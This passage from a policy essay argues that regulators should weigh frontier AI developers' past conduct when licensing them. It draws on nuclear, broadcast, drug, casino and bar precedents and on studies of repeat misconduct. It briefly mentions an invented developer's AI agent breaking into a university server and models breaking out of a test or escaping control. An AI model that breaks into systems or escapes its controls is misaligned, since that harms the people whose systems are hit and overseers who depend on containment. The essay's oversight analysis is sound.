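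If an official is careful not to reveal a bias against a company, the best evidence of it is how the agency treated similar companies. That evidence exists only if the agency publishes its findings every time, including when it approves a release or decides not to investigate. If Commerce had explained in writing why it suspended Fable 5 but let GPT-5.5 stay on sale, Sexton could have checked his suspicion instead of asking a question. Officials would sometimes have to leave out technical details that could help attackers, but they could still state the standard and the result.

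### Executives who cannot police themselves

Even if political bias makes officials poor judges of companies, the companies still have to answer to somebody, and some politicians think recent conduct shows that executives cannot be left to regulate themselves. In December 2026 the Senate Banking Committee questioned Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, over what AP described as an affair with a suspected Chinese spy that could have let more powerful chips reach Beijing. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, said Huang's actions "demonstrate exactly why he cannot be trusted", and that Congress therefore had an obligation to pass laws.

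Warren generalizes from one man to an industry, and Nvidia sells chips to AI developers but isn't bound by their promises about their models. The affair itself would be a poor reason to refuse a license. It would become relevant if a regulator had evidence that it had influenced what Nvidia told the government or where its chips went. But Warren was asking for laws that would bind every company, whatever officials thought of its chief executive. ARI also wants binding federal rules, and asks that the consequences of breaking them not be "subject to political whims". A statute with fixed duties would give less freedom to both untrustworthy executives and officials with a grudge, though someone would still have to decide when a company had broken it.

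## What the cases share and whether past conduct predicts later conduct

Anyone who judges a company by its record assumes that past conduct helps predict later conduct. The table compares eight of the cases. It leaves out the disputes over Fox, ABC and Fable 5, where much of the argument was about the officials' motives.

| Case | What critics alleged | Who knew | What was proven | Outcome | What restored trust |
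|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Texas | Threats to inspectors, weak control of the builder | Site managers; the owner knew too little | Most of the violations, which the owner accepted | Licensed | New contractor, new managers, retraining |
| Three Mile Island | Falsified leak tests, cheating on examinations | Operators and supervisors; no proof against top executives | Criminal falsification, by guilty plea | Undamaged reactor restarted | New operating company, outside directors, limits on former staff |
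| Seabrook | Owner too poor to run the plant safely | Everyone, from public accounts | Bankruptcy | Licensed | Guarantee for dismantling costs, prospect of income |
| RKO General | Trade deals, parent's bribes, evasive filings | Parent's managers; no proof that RKO's officers knew of the bribes | Lack of candor | Lost one station, gave up about a third of the price of others | Nothing |
| Contemporary Media | Owner's crimes, false reports about his role | Owner and station managers | 12 felonies, intent to deceive | Lost its licenses | Nothing; it broke its promise to exclude him |
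| Ranbaxy | False test data | Laboratory staff at least | False records, seven felonies | Plant's data frozen since 2009 | Nothing yet at that plant |
| Crown Melbourne | Money laundering, unpaid tax, misleading the regulator | Executives and company lawyers; some directors denied knowing | All three, by official inquiry | Kept its license under supervision | New owners and board, two years of supervised conduct |
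| OpenAI in Australia | Late report of a breach | Security staff; unclear whether the chief executive knew | The breach and the delay, but not intent | Apology; no license at stake | Unsettled; a later notice took 48 hours |

### Patterns and exceptions

Lying to the regulator usually counted for more than the original fault, as it did for RKO and Contemporary Media. But deception alone did not decide the outcome. Metropolitan Edison and Crown both misled their regulators, who still allowed the reactor and the casino to operate.

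The difference may come from how easily the government could replace each licensee, since a regulator can be stricter about honesty when someone else is waiting for the license. Several groups wanted RKO's television channel in Boston, while Crown and the reactor's owner were hard to replace.

Outright refusal is rare in law as well as in nuclear power. Lawyers in the United States must also show good character before they can practice. *The Folly of Expecting Evil* (Levin, 2014) reports that Connecticut turned away about 0.14 percent of applicants on these grounds, and that some other states turned away between 0.18 and 1 percent. These low rates show that regulators hesitate to refuse, but they do not prove that the requirement has no effect, because some people with bad records never apply and some applicants reform under threat, as Houston did at South Texas.

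New managers were usually enough to satisfy a regulator, at least when combined with new procedures. But Contemporary Media's owner came back, and Crown also needed new owners and a supervisor. The table records what regulators accepted, not whether the new managers ran things better.

### How AI developers differ

There are only a few frontier developers, so refusing one of them permission to operate would remove a noticeable part of the industry. A government would therefore be closer to Victoria's position than to the FCC's. A dozen companies are also too small a sample to show how often a developer that breaks promises goes on to mislead officials.

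Staff can leave quickly, which makes it harder to tell who is responsible for a developer's record. Both leaders of OpenAI's alignment team left within a year of its creation. A regulator that asked whether the people behind a broken promise were still in charge, as the NRC did at Three Mile Island, might get a different answer every few months.

No frontier AI developer has had a license to lose. That makes their record since 2023 more informative in one way, because it shows how they behave when the threat of penalties is fairly weak. But they might do better under a licensing system than that record suggests.

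Models also change much faster than reactors. OpenAI alone released at least three major models between February and September 2026. Two years of supervision, like Crown's, would cover several generations of models, and a finding about the safeguards on one model might not apply to the next. But frequent releases quickly produce evidence about a developer's conduct, since it has to decide every few months whether to follow its own rules.

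### What lawyers' files predicted

The cases cannot show whether the regulators judged correctly, because nobody knows, for example, how RKO would have run its Boston station if it had kept it. Levin gives the extreme example of Matthew Hale, a white supremacist whom Illinois refused to admit to the bar and who was later sentenced to 40 years for soliciting the murder of a federal judge. Even in his case, she writes, nobody can know whether he would have taken a different path as a lawyer.

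Because the bar admits nearly everybody, though, researchers can compare what it knew about applicants with what those applicants did later. *The Questionable Character of the Bar's Character and Fitness Inquiry* (Levin, Zozula and Siegelman, 2015) studied lawyers who joined the Connecticut bar between 1989 and 1992. By 2009 the state had disciplined 152 of them, about 2.4 percent. The study compared their application files with those of a random sample of lawyers who had never been disciplined. The final analysis covered 1,343 people.

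The disciplined lawyers had somewhat worse records as applicants. Of these lawyers, 23.8 percent had overdue credit accounts, compared with 7.2 percent of the others, and 5.6 percent had a criminal conviction, compared with 2.1 percent. With other factors held constant, overdue accounts raised the chance of discipline by about 2.7 percentage points, and being male raised it by 2.5 points. A conviction raised it by about 1.1 points, which was too small to distinguish from chance.

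The researchers then built a statistical model that used all the information in the files. It correctly identified only two of the 145 disciplined lawyers whose files they could find.

That result slightly understates how useful the files were. The model counted a lawyer as a future offender only if the estimated chance of discipline was above 50 percent, and estimates for a rare event seldom get that high. But Levin's main point still holds, because even a warning sign that doubles the risk raises it only from 2.4 percent to about 5 percent, and no bar would reject an applicant with a 95 percent chance of a clean career.

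The study had other limits. Applicants supplied much of the information themselves, and none of the files mentioned punishment for cheating, although 40 to 60 percent of undergraduates in the late 1980s admitted to academic dishonesty. Disciplinary records also leave out misconduct that nobody reports. And the warning signs may reflect money more than character. Applicants with debts are more likely to have attended lower-ranked law schools and to work alone or in small firms, where lawyers face discipline more often, sometimes for failing to return phone calls.

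Debts and traffic tickets belong to the broad idea of character, which has little to do with honesty toward a regulator. Levin also describes studies of conduct closer to the job in other professions. In one, researchers compared 235 doctors disciplined by medical boards to a control group and found that discipline was strongly associated with unprofessional behavior that supervisors had noted in medical school. In another, hospital trainees with low ratings for professionalism or low examination scores were nearly twice as likely to face discipline later. Most of these trainees were never disciplined, however, and the researchers called their conduct "a weak signal for the rare event of disciplinary action."

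The finding most relevant to candor is that police officers who had left things out of their life histories when they applied, or given inconsistent accounts, were more likely to be disciplined once hired.

### Firms that offend again

Companies also have records of past conduct, and those of investment firms are among the best. In the United States, these firms must file a form with the SEC that discloses past legal and regulatory violations and conflicts of interest. Dimmock and Gerken (2011), in *Finding Bernie Madoff*, collected the forms of 13,853 firms from 2001 to 2006 and matched them with frauds that the SEC had uncovered by July 2010. They used the disclosures to estimate each firm's risk of committing fraud in the following year.

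The model would never have predicted fraud at a 50 percent threshold, so the researchers set it to flag 5 percent of the records with no fraud. It then caught 150 of 517 frauds, or 29 percent, nearly six times as many as random guessing would have caught. It also raised 2,673 false alarms, so about 19 of every 20 alarms were wrong. A regulator could use such a model to decide which firms to inspect, but it would be a very poor basis for refusing licenses.

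Past violations were among the useful predictors, even though most were minor, such as a filing a few days late. Fewer than 4 percent of the firms that reported a violation had a previous fraud. The paper suggests that small violations are a sign of poor internal controls or unethical managers. But a firm also had to report violations by companies under common ownership, so a long list could just mean it belonged to a large financial group.

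Dimmock, Farizo and Gerken (2018) revisited the model with data from a longer period and found that past legal and regulatory violations still helped predict fraud. About 20 percent of the yearly records showed a past violation, and those records contained 47 percent of the frauds.

Two of their other results are less encouraging for a regulator. The earlier study had found that firms with a previous fraud were more likely to commit another, but that link disappeared in the longer data, in which few such firms survived. Fraud by top executives was also much harder to predict than fraud by a rogue employee. At the same alarm threshold, the model caught about 21 percent of frauds that involved senior managers and 62 percent of those by lone employees. Executives who plan a fraud can also design the firm to hide it. A record of violations is therefore least informative about senior managers,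 whose honesty matters most to a licensing agency.

The pattern of repeat misconduct is clearer among individual financial advisers. Egan, Matvos and Seru, in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, found that 7 percent of American advisers had a record of misconduct and that about a third of those were repeat offenders. An adviser with a record was five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. The absolute increase in risk was modest, at about 2 percentage points a year according to Egan and colleagues' slides on the study.

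Repeat offending by companies is harder to interpret because large companies have more opportunities to break the law. *Corporate Crime and Punishment*, by Lund and Sarin, found that repeat offenders among public companies were much larger than other offenders but paid smaller fines relative to their revenue and market value. Lund and Sarin treat the small fines as a possible reason these companies offend again. If they are right, larger fines might change some companies' behavior without changing their character.

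*Corporate recidivism in emerging economies* cites figures from China's securities regulator, which penalized 266 of 1,036 listed companies between 2001 and 2008. Of those 266, 93 were repeat violators. By a rough calculation, fewer than 40 companies would have received two or more penalties if penalties had fallen at random. Some companies therefore seem more prone to misconduct than others, unless the regulator was just watching more closely the ones it had already caught.

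That doubt applies to nearly all of this research, because it counts only detected misconduct. Florida's bar sometimes admits lawyers on conditions, usually because of addiction or mental illness. It later disciplined 4 of the 20 it admitted this way in 1998 and 6 of the 24 in 1999, a much higher rate than Connecticut's 2.4 percent. The bar may have identified the right people to worry about, but it was also monitoring them, and it disciplined some just for missing a drug test.

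These studies predict fraud or discipline, but an AI regulator would also want to know whether a poor record predicts accidents. Yorio and Moore examined whether less serious incidents at a mine affect the chance of a fatal accident there in later years. Even a strong link would be better evidence about competence than about honesty. Measuring it would also depend on honest reporting, since a mine that hides its minor injuries looks safer than one that records them all.

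### Broken promises and proven lies

The kind of misconduct in a record matters more than the amount. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 developers, 100 will someday make a material misreport to a regulator, so a developer chosen at random has a 10 percent risk of doing so.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 developers will later misreport, and that 60 percent of them have broken a public promise, compared with 30 percent of the other 900. Then 330 developers have broken a promise, and 60 of them, or about 18 percent, will misreport. That is nearly double the 10 percent rate for all developers, but more than four out of five developers with a broken promise will report honestly.

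Now suppose that 30 percent of the future misreporters have told a proven, deliberate falsehood, compared with 2 percent of the others. That makes 30 misreporters and 18 others, so the risk for a developer with a proven falsehood is 30 in 48, or about 63 percent. The falsehood is much stronger evidence than the broken promise, although only half as many misreporters have one in their past. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more common the misconduct is among misreporters than among everyone else, and that ratio is 2 to 1 for the broken promise and 15 to 1 for the falsehood.

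The first ratio is realistic, since it is close to the 2.4 to 1 ratio for past violations at investment firms. The second is a guess, because none of the studies above provides a comparable figure for proven lies to a regulator, though honest companies probably seldom tell them.

A clean record is weaker evidence than a bad one. In the example, a developer with no broken promise still has a 6 percent risk of misreporting, and one with no proven falsehood has a 7 percent risk, because most future misreporters have not been caught in a lie.

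The results also depend heavily on the starting risk. At 2.4 percent, the rate of discipline in Connecticut, a broken promise would raise the risk to only about 5 percent and a proven falsehood to about 27 percent. The results also depend on accurate findings. If officials wrongly labeled honest mistakes as lies, so that 6 percent of honest developers had a falsehood on their record instead of 2 percent, the 63 percent risk would fall to about 36 percent. False findings made to punish a company for its politics would weaken the prediction in the same way.

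### Whether a company has a character

Some critics would reject the whole exercise because they doubt that character is stable enough to predict anything. Levin points out that the bar's idea of good character comes from moral philosophy rather than psychology. Research suggests that most people are sometimes dishonest, depending on the circumstances and whom they are dealing with. Personality has some connection with ethical behavior, but the workplace matters a great deal, and new lawyers often learn how to behave from the lawyers around them.

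The objection seems even stronger for companies. A company has no conscience, and its staff and owners can all change while its name stays the same. On this view, talk of a company's character is a misleading way of describing what different employees did under different pressures.

For licensing, however, what matters is whether a company's conduct is consistent over time, even if the cause is not a corporate conscience. Egan and colleagues found that firms with persistent misconduct exist alongside firms with clean records, and they suggest that some firms specialize in misconduct and cater to unsophisticated customers. This is more a business model than a personality, but a regulator could still use it to predict what such a firm will do next.

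Elise Bant's point in the Crown inquiry about systems and habits applies here too. Bonuses that reward speed and a legal department used to finding excuses will push new employees in the same direction as the old ones. If circumstances explain conduct, a regulator should ask whether the circumstances have changed. A broken promise from 2023 is much more informative if the company still faces the same pressures.

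The critics are right that a company's record can mislead when companies faced different tests. A developer that reached dangerous capabilities first would have had more chances to break its safety commitments than one that lagged behind, whose clean record would show only that its commitments had not yet been tested. Comparing companies at similar moments, such as the weeks before a major release, would be fairer than counting their failures.

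The importance of circumstances is a bigger problem for the remedy regulators most often accept, which is replacing managers. New managers may change little if pressure and habit caused the misconduct. An AI developer could replace its chief executive after a scandal, but the new one would face the same competitors and investors.

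## How a regulator could judge an AI developer's record

Past misconduct by lawyers and investment firms predicts later misconduct only weakly, so a regulator that refused every developer with a blemish on its record would mostly turn away honest ones. It would do better to use the record to decide how closely to check a developer's work, and to refuse a license only in rare cases. Nuclear, broadcasting, drug and casino regulators have tried most parts of this procedure, and some of their attempts are examples of what to avoid.

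### What the developer files

A developer would submit its record under oath when applying to train or release a model, as applicants for reactor licenses do. The regulator should ask specific questions, because developers would answer a general one about good character by praising themselves.

The filing would give the wording and date of every version of the company's public safety commitments. It would list every incident in which a model got past its controls, with the dates when staff first recorded it and when the company told those affected. It would also include any finding by a court or agency that the company had made a false statement. If the company had weakened a commitment, the filing would include the internal documents behind the change, which outsiders lacked when Anthropic amended its pledge to pause.

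The chief executive would sign the filing, as the FDA requires when a drug company reapplies after fraud, and would then find it hard to claim that no one had passed on the bad news.

The developer would also have to keep the filing current. The FCC's 30-day deadline would be too long for a break-in. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a US House bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, would give a developer 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, starting when it knows enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. The bill counts loss of control of a model as such an incident even if no one is hurt, so it might have covered the Medicare breach, which California's law probably does not.

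### Who finds the facts

A regulator cannot rely only on the company for information. One operator and a prosecutor revealed more about the falsified leak tests at Three Mile Island than the hearings did. An AI regulator would need investigators who can demand documents and question staff, as the royal commission on Crown could, and a safe way for employees to contact them. The investigators should also look into credible claims of concealment without first demanding the supporting facts that the NRC expects from outsiders.

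The people who investigate a developer should not also decide what the evidence proves. At the South Texas nuclear plant, the NRC's staff exposed the violations and later drafted the decision that cleared the company. The NRC's old licensing boards are a reasonable model for a panel to judge the evidence, provided that its members serve fixed terms. Officials who negotiate with developers, as Commerce Department officials did over Fable 5, should not sit on the panel.

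For misconduct unrelated to AI, the panel could follow the FCC's 1986 policy and wait for a court or another agency to rule. But it should limit how long it waits, because the restart hearings at Three Mile Island never returned to the leak tests after putting them off.

### The company's answer and the standard of proof

The developer would see the draft findings and the evidence before the panel decided anything. Documents may be enough when the company's own filings contradict each other. When the question is what a particular person knew, the panel should hear that person, as the court in the RKO case required.

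The FRONTIER Act sets a workable timetable for challenging emergency orders against dangerous models. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the commerce secretary must hold it and decide within 30 days of the request. The government has to hand over everything it relied on and show that adequate evidence supports the order.

The standard of proof should depend on the charge. A regulator can settle most disputes about late reports by checking dates, so "more likely than not" is good enough. A charge of deliberate deception needs a stricter standard, because a false finding of deception makes every other such finding weaker evidence. One option is "clear and convincing evidence", which the bill requires from anyone suing an outside verifier for willful misconduct.

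A strict standard for proving dishonesty will miss some liars. The regulator can accept this because it can check a developer's work without proving a lie, just as the FDA can stop relying on a company's data without proving intent.

Once the panel has found serious deception, the company should have to prove that it has reformed. Crown had to leave its regulator "clearly satisfied" that it had done so, and doubt counted against it.

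### Whose conduct counts

A developer's record should stay with the company. People change jobs often in this industry, so if the record followed individuals, many companies would have none. Under the South Texas ruling, the company's record includes what its managers should have known and what they let contractors do.

The panel would then ask, as the NRC did at Three Mile Island, whether the people responsible still hold jobs that matter to the application. If they have left, it would ask whether the pressure that led to the conduct remains. A developer that dismisses an executive over a misleading report but still pays bonuses for releasing on schedule should get little credit. Someone should also check later that the people who left have stayed away, because Contemporary Media's owner was advising his stations again within months.

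The regulator needs to judge individuals in a separate proceeding, like the one the NRC opened after Three Mile Island. Otherwise, a manager who misled the regulator could move to another company with a clean record.

### Grading the conduct

Intent matters most, as it does under the FCC's rule on false statements. Materiality will rarely be in dispute if the regulator follows Brown and treats any fact it asked for as material.

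The nexus requirement from the NRC's Millstone ruling needs adapting for AI developers. The panel should ask whether an application relies on the same people or the same kind of report involved in the past misconduct. A false statement about one model's safety tests is relevant to every application that relies on the developer's own tests, while an executive's tax offense is usually irrelevant. This would prevent companies from treating each application as unrelated to earlier false statements, without requiring the panel to review their whole history every time.

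The FCC also considers how long ago the misconduct happened. Years are a poor measure for companies that may release several models in one year, so the panel could instead count the decisions a developer has made since the misconduct. Three releases in which independent testers confirmed the developer's results would be better evidence of its honesty than a few uneventful years.

The panel would take the idea of a pattern or practice from the FDA and ask whether separate faults protected the same interest, such as a release date. It would count remediation only if somebody outside the company had checked it. It would also give credit for reporting a fault promptly, for the reasons the Australian case suggests.

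A regulator should not convert an AI developer's record into points and add them up. Enough late reports would then count as much as a lie, though lateness often shows only that a company is disorganized.

### Review by a court

The panel would always publish its findings, even when it takes no action, so that a court could review them and outsiders could compare how it treats different companies. The disputes over ABC and Fable 5 showed the need for this.

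Speed also matters, because a slow case helped RKO but would have hurt Anthropic. The FRONTIER Act would have a single federal court in Washington hear challenges to emergency orders and require it to act quickly. But the court could not review a provisional order unless the developer claimed that the law itself was unconstitutional, and such an order could last 45 days, two and a half times as long as Fable 5 was off the market.

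A regulator could reduce the harm on both sides by imposing light measures immediately but not refusing a license until after the hearing, unless the model itself is dangerous.

### From repeated tests to refusal

The lightest response to a bad record is to have someone else repeat the developer's reported tests, much as the FDA wanted outsiders to check Ranbaxy's data. Rerunning a test on a model should be much quicker than storing tablets for a year, so this measure need not burden a developer nearly as much as it did Ranbaxy. The testers would need the exact version that the developer plans to release.

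Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* for outside assessment of safety and security practices at leading AI companies generally. If every developer faced such audits, a developer's record would only have to determine how often and how deeply it was audited.

Repeated tests cannot show whether staff ignore alarms during training or tell the truth about incidents. To find out, the regulator could place evaluators inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic has already let some in voluntarily, so requiring this would add something only if the developer could not choose the evaluators, restrict them or send them away. The evaluators would report what they saw but would have no power to stop it.

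A special manager, like the one at Crown, could give orders to the board, and the license would lapse at the end of a fixed period unless the regulator was satisfied. The measure suits a developer whose managers have deceived the regulator but whose models many people depend on. It is riskier than in a casino, because an official who can overrule the board of a frontier developer has power over systems with military uses. The disputes over ABC and Fable 5 give reason to doubt that a government would use that power only for safety. To reduce that risk, a court could appoint the manager and limit the manager's orders to safety, security and reporting.

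Refusal is the last resort, and it need not cover the whole company. Under the staged licensing that Smith described, a regulator could refuse permission for a single release. Customers would still have the developer's older models and its competitors' new ones, so blocking one release would do less harm than closing Melbourne's only casino. Barring a developer entirely makes sense if the managers who deceived the regulator still control it and lighter measures have failed.

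### Why a good record cannot excuse a failed test

A good record makes a developer's reports more believable, including its reports of failure. The regulator in the earlier example was 80 percent sure a product was safe. A failed test lowers its confidence to about 18 percent, because the test fails 90 percent of unsafe products and only 5 percent of safe ones. If the regulator admired the developer so much that it started out 95 percent sure, it would still be only about 51 percent sure after a failed test, which is a poor basis for releasing a model that might help someone build a weapon.

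Safe models sometimes fail tests. The remedy is to rerun the test or use a better one, and a developer with a bad record should be able to ask for that too.

Carpenter and Ezell (2024) point out in *An FDA for AI?* that good standing with the FDA can improve a drug company's chance of approval and shorten its wait. Some of this advantage is justified, since passing results are stronger evidence when they come from an honest company. But standing is evidence about the company, and careful companies still make dangerous products. For example, outside reviewers ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment a few weeks before its models broke out of one of its tests.

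If a dishonest developer's model passes government-run tests, the regulator has good evidence about the model. But it still has to consider whether the developer will monitor the model after release and report problems.

### One developer with three faults

Larch, an invented developer, applies to release a new model, and its record has three entries.

Larch had promised outside testers eight weeks with every model. Six weeks before an earlier release, it cut this to three weeks and explained publicly that competitors gave testers even less time. Some months later, one of its agents broke into a university's server. Only Larch's security staff noticed the break-in, and they recorded it. The company took 40 days to tell the university, although the law allowed three. Last year Larch told the regulator that outside testers had checked whether the final version of a model would help with biological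 weapons. They had checked only an earlier version, and the executive who signed the statement had been told this by email.

Suppose, as before, that one developer in ten will someday misreport something material. Suppose also that these developers are 1.2 times as likely as others to have openly amended a commitment, as Larch did, 1.5 times as likely to have filed an incident report late, and 15 times as likely to have told a proven falsehood. These ratios are guesses, but they illustrate how differently the entries should count.

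| Larch's record | Risk of a later misreport | Response |
|---|---|---|
| No entries | 10% | Ordinary tests and audits |
| Amended commitment | 12% | No penalty; the panel reads the internal papers and may write the eight weeks into the license |
| Late incident report | 14% | Reduced fine, outside audit of the incident logs |
| Amended commitment and late report | 17% | Both of those responses |
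| False statement | 63% | Outsiders repeat all of Larch's safety tests, evaluators stay for three releases, the executive stops handling filings |
| All three | 75% | The same, plus an investigation of Larch's excuses for the other two |

The false statement accounts for nearly all of the increase in risk. The other two faults together add little, and a regulator that refused a license over them would be wrong about five times out of six. If the false statement were its only fault, Larch could still release its model after passing the repeated tests.

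The 75 percent comes from multiplying the three ratios, which assumes that the faults are unrelated. If one cause, such as pressure to release on time, produced all three, the true figure would be lower. But Larch's reason for shortening the tests and its explanation for the 40 days both rest on its word, which the panel should trust much less after the false statement.

Investigators would therefore look for the documents behind each incident. If these support Larch's account, the panel should respond no more harshly than it would to the false statement alone. If they show that testers had found a problem before Larch cut their testing time, or that executives held back the university's notice until investors had signed, the company has misled people about safety three times to protect its business. The panel could then refuse this release and, if the same executives are still in charge,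 appoint a special manager.

### What the current proposals would count

As of early December 2026, none of the main American proposals would let a regulator consider a developer's past conduct when deciding whether the developer may train or release a model. The text of the FRONTIER Act contains no such provision, and published descriptions of the others include none.

The FRONTIER Act, which had 11 co-sponsors from both parties according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), would at least create an official record. Every developer above a certain size would have to hire an outside auditor each year to report whether it had substantially complied with its own safety framework. The developer would have to publish the report, with redactions, but no permission would depend on the result.

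The bill's disclosure requirement resembles a license, since a large developer may not develop or operate a frontier model without a disclosure statement on file. The statement gives the company's names, offices, main owners and contacts, but doesn't have to cover its conduct.

The bill does require licenses for the outside organizations that would assess the biggest developers, those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. The government would have to revoke an organization's license if its plan for doing the work proved materially misleading, or if it departed from the plan in a way that seriously impaired its work. A dishonest developer would instead face fines of up to $1 million a day.

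A developer's record could still count informally. The bill lets the Commerce Department order a new assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings, and a sensible official would order more of them for a developer that had lied. But emergency orders depend on whether a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would probably stop states from making approval depend on a developer's record, because it overrides new state requirements on auditing and verification.

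The Senate's plan was less settled. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reported that negotiators might let the commerce secretary send government auditors to test products and demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Reuters could not determine what steps would count as reasonable. According to Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (2026), negotiators also wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, subject to challenge in federal court. A final text could count past compliance as part of taking reasonable steps, but neither report suggests this.

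*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill summary by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, proposes banning AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks. It would also pause advanced development until a new agency has rules and a process for reviewing models. Companies that violated the ban or the pause would face "the corporate death penalty", and individuals up to 20 years in prison. This is the harshest treatment of a company's conduct in any of the proposals, but it punishes breaches of the new law, and the summary does not mention the developer's history as part of the model review.

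Anthropic's private draft bill is the narrowest. According to the law firm Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), only the Commerce Department could act against a model, by asking a federal judge in Washington to halt it. The model would have to pose a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping control. A developer caught lying about its tests would not face a halt unless its model met that standard.

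Anthropic's chief executive has since gone further, proposing five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek report, describes them as risk assessments that cover internal use, mandatory testing by the state or licensed outsiders, embedded evaluators, a waiting period before a powerful model may help build its successors, and a power to block models whose safeguards are inadequate for their abilities. Each principle depends on the model or applies equally to every company.

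That is odd, because Amodei himself appeals to conduct. He writes that Anthropic's track record validates its strategy, and InfoCom reports his argument that a single company going back on its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public. If so, a regulator should want to know which companies have gone back on theirs. Anthropic's own trial of the waiting period will last 14 days, compared with the 60 to 90 he wants in the law.

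Earlier in the year, Amodei had suggested the Federal Aviation Administration as a model because it requires technical testing of aircraft. The agency also certifies airlines and pilots, but his five principles leave out that part of the comparison.

The plans for breach reporting and criminal liability that Australian ministers described in the autumn would not make a company's past conduct a condition of operating there either.

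Any American bill faces a difficult path. Democrats will control the next Congress with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). President Trump has suggested that he would not sign new AI rules, and if every member voted, overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate.

### The case against licensing AI at all

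Carpenter and Ezell argue that licensing in which a regulator decides whether a company may go ahead based on required tests works for medicines under conditions that frontier AI does not meet well. The FDA regulates a molecule, which stays the same after approval. Its scientists know most of the harms a drug can cause, such as liver damage, and have standard ways to measure those harms. They see trial results on roughly the same schedule as the company. An AI model is harder to define, nobody can attach reliable probabilities to its worst harms, and several companies may share in building and deploying it.

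These are strong objections to copying the FDA. Tests have improved since 2024, but Anthropic (2026) still called the discipline of evaluating and governing frontier AI "young" in its June policy framework. A license based on immature tests could reassure people without protecting them.

The objections to approving AI products are weaker against judging their developers. Carpenter and Ezell say that approval is easier to run when there are few companies and the regulator can identify them, as is true of frontier AI. If officials cannot define the product, the company is the more stable thing to regulate. Carpenter and Ezell also say that drug companies behave well in front of the FDA because the newest drugs make the most money, so a company always has another application coming. AI developers would have the same incentive, since their models lose much of their value within months.

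Some also fear that licensing would protect the companies already at the top. Smith, who favors licensing, warned that overbroad rules could lock in a handful of powerful firms. Judging records could make this worse, because newcomers have no record and officials tend to trust people they have dealt with before. But incumbents have the longest lists of incidents and amended promises, so close scrutiny would fall mostly on them. A regulator could reduce the danger by treating a blank record as neutral and refusing to shorten any safety test because of a good record. Companies would still have to pay for lawyers and audits, which is a reason to exempt small developers from the heaviest duties, as the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's framework both do.

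Some people who want much stricter control also distrust licensing. Common Dreams quotes Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, who think scientists cannot reliably determine what a model might do in the future. They warn that companies could "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". A panel that examined developers' records would reduce this risk somewhat, because it could act on a lie without understanding the model. But it would not help when an honest developer was wrong about its own model, which may be the greater danger.

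Opponents say the rules would slow American companies while China catches up, an argument Trump has used, or that lawsuits can deal with harm. Carpenter and Ezell note that licensing already coexists with liability in many fields. Lawsuits come after the damage, though, and a developer may not have enough money to cover a catastrophe.

Much of the procedure would work without a license. The FRONTIER Act could require the Commerce Department to order repeat assessments whenever a developer was proven to have made a false statement. But with no license to deny or revoke, the government would lack the threat that pushed Houston and Crown to reform. A rich developer could pay the fines and keep releasing models, even if nobody believed its reports, until one of the models caused an emergency.
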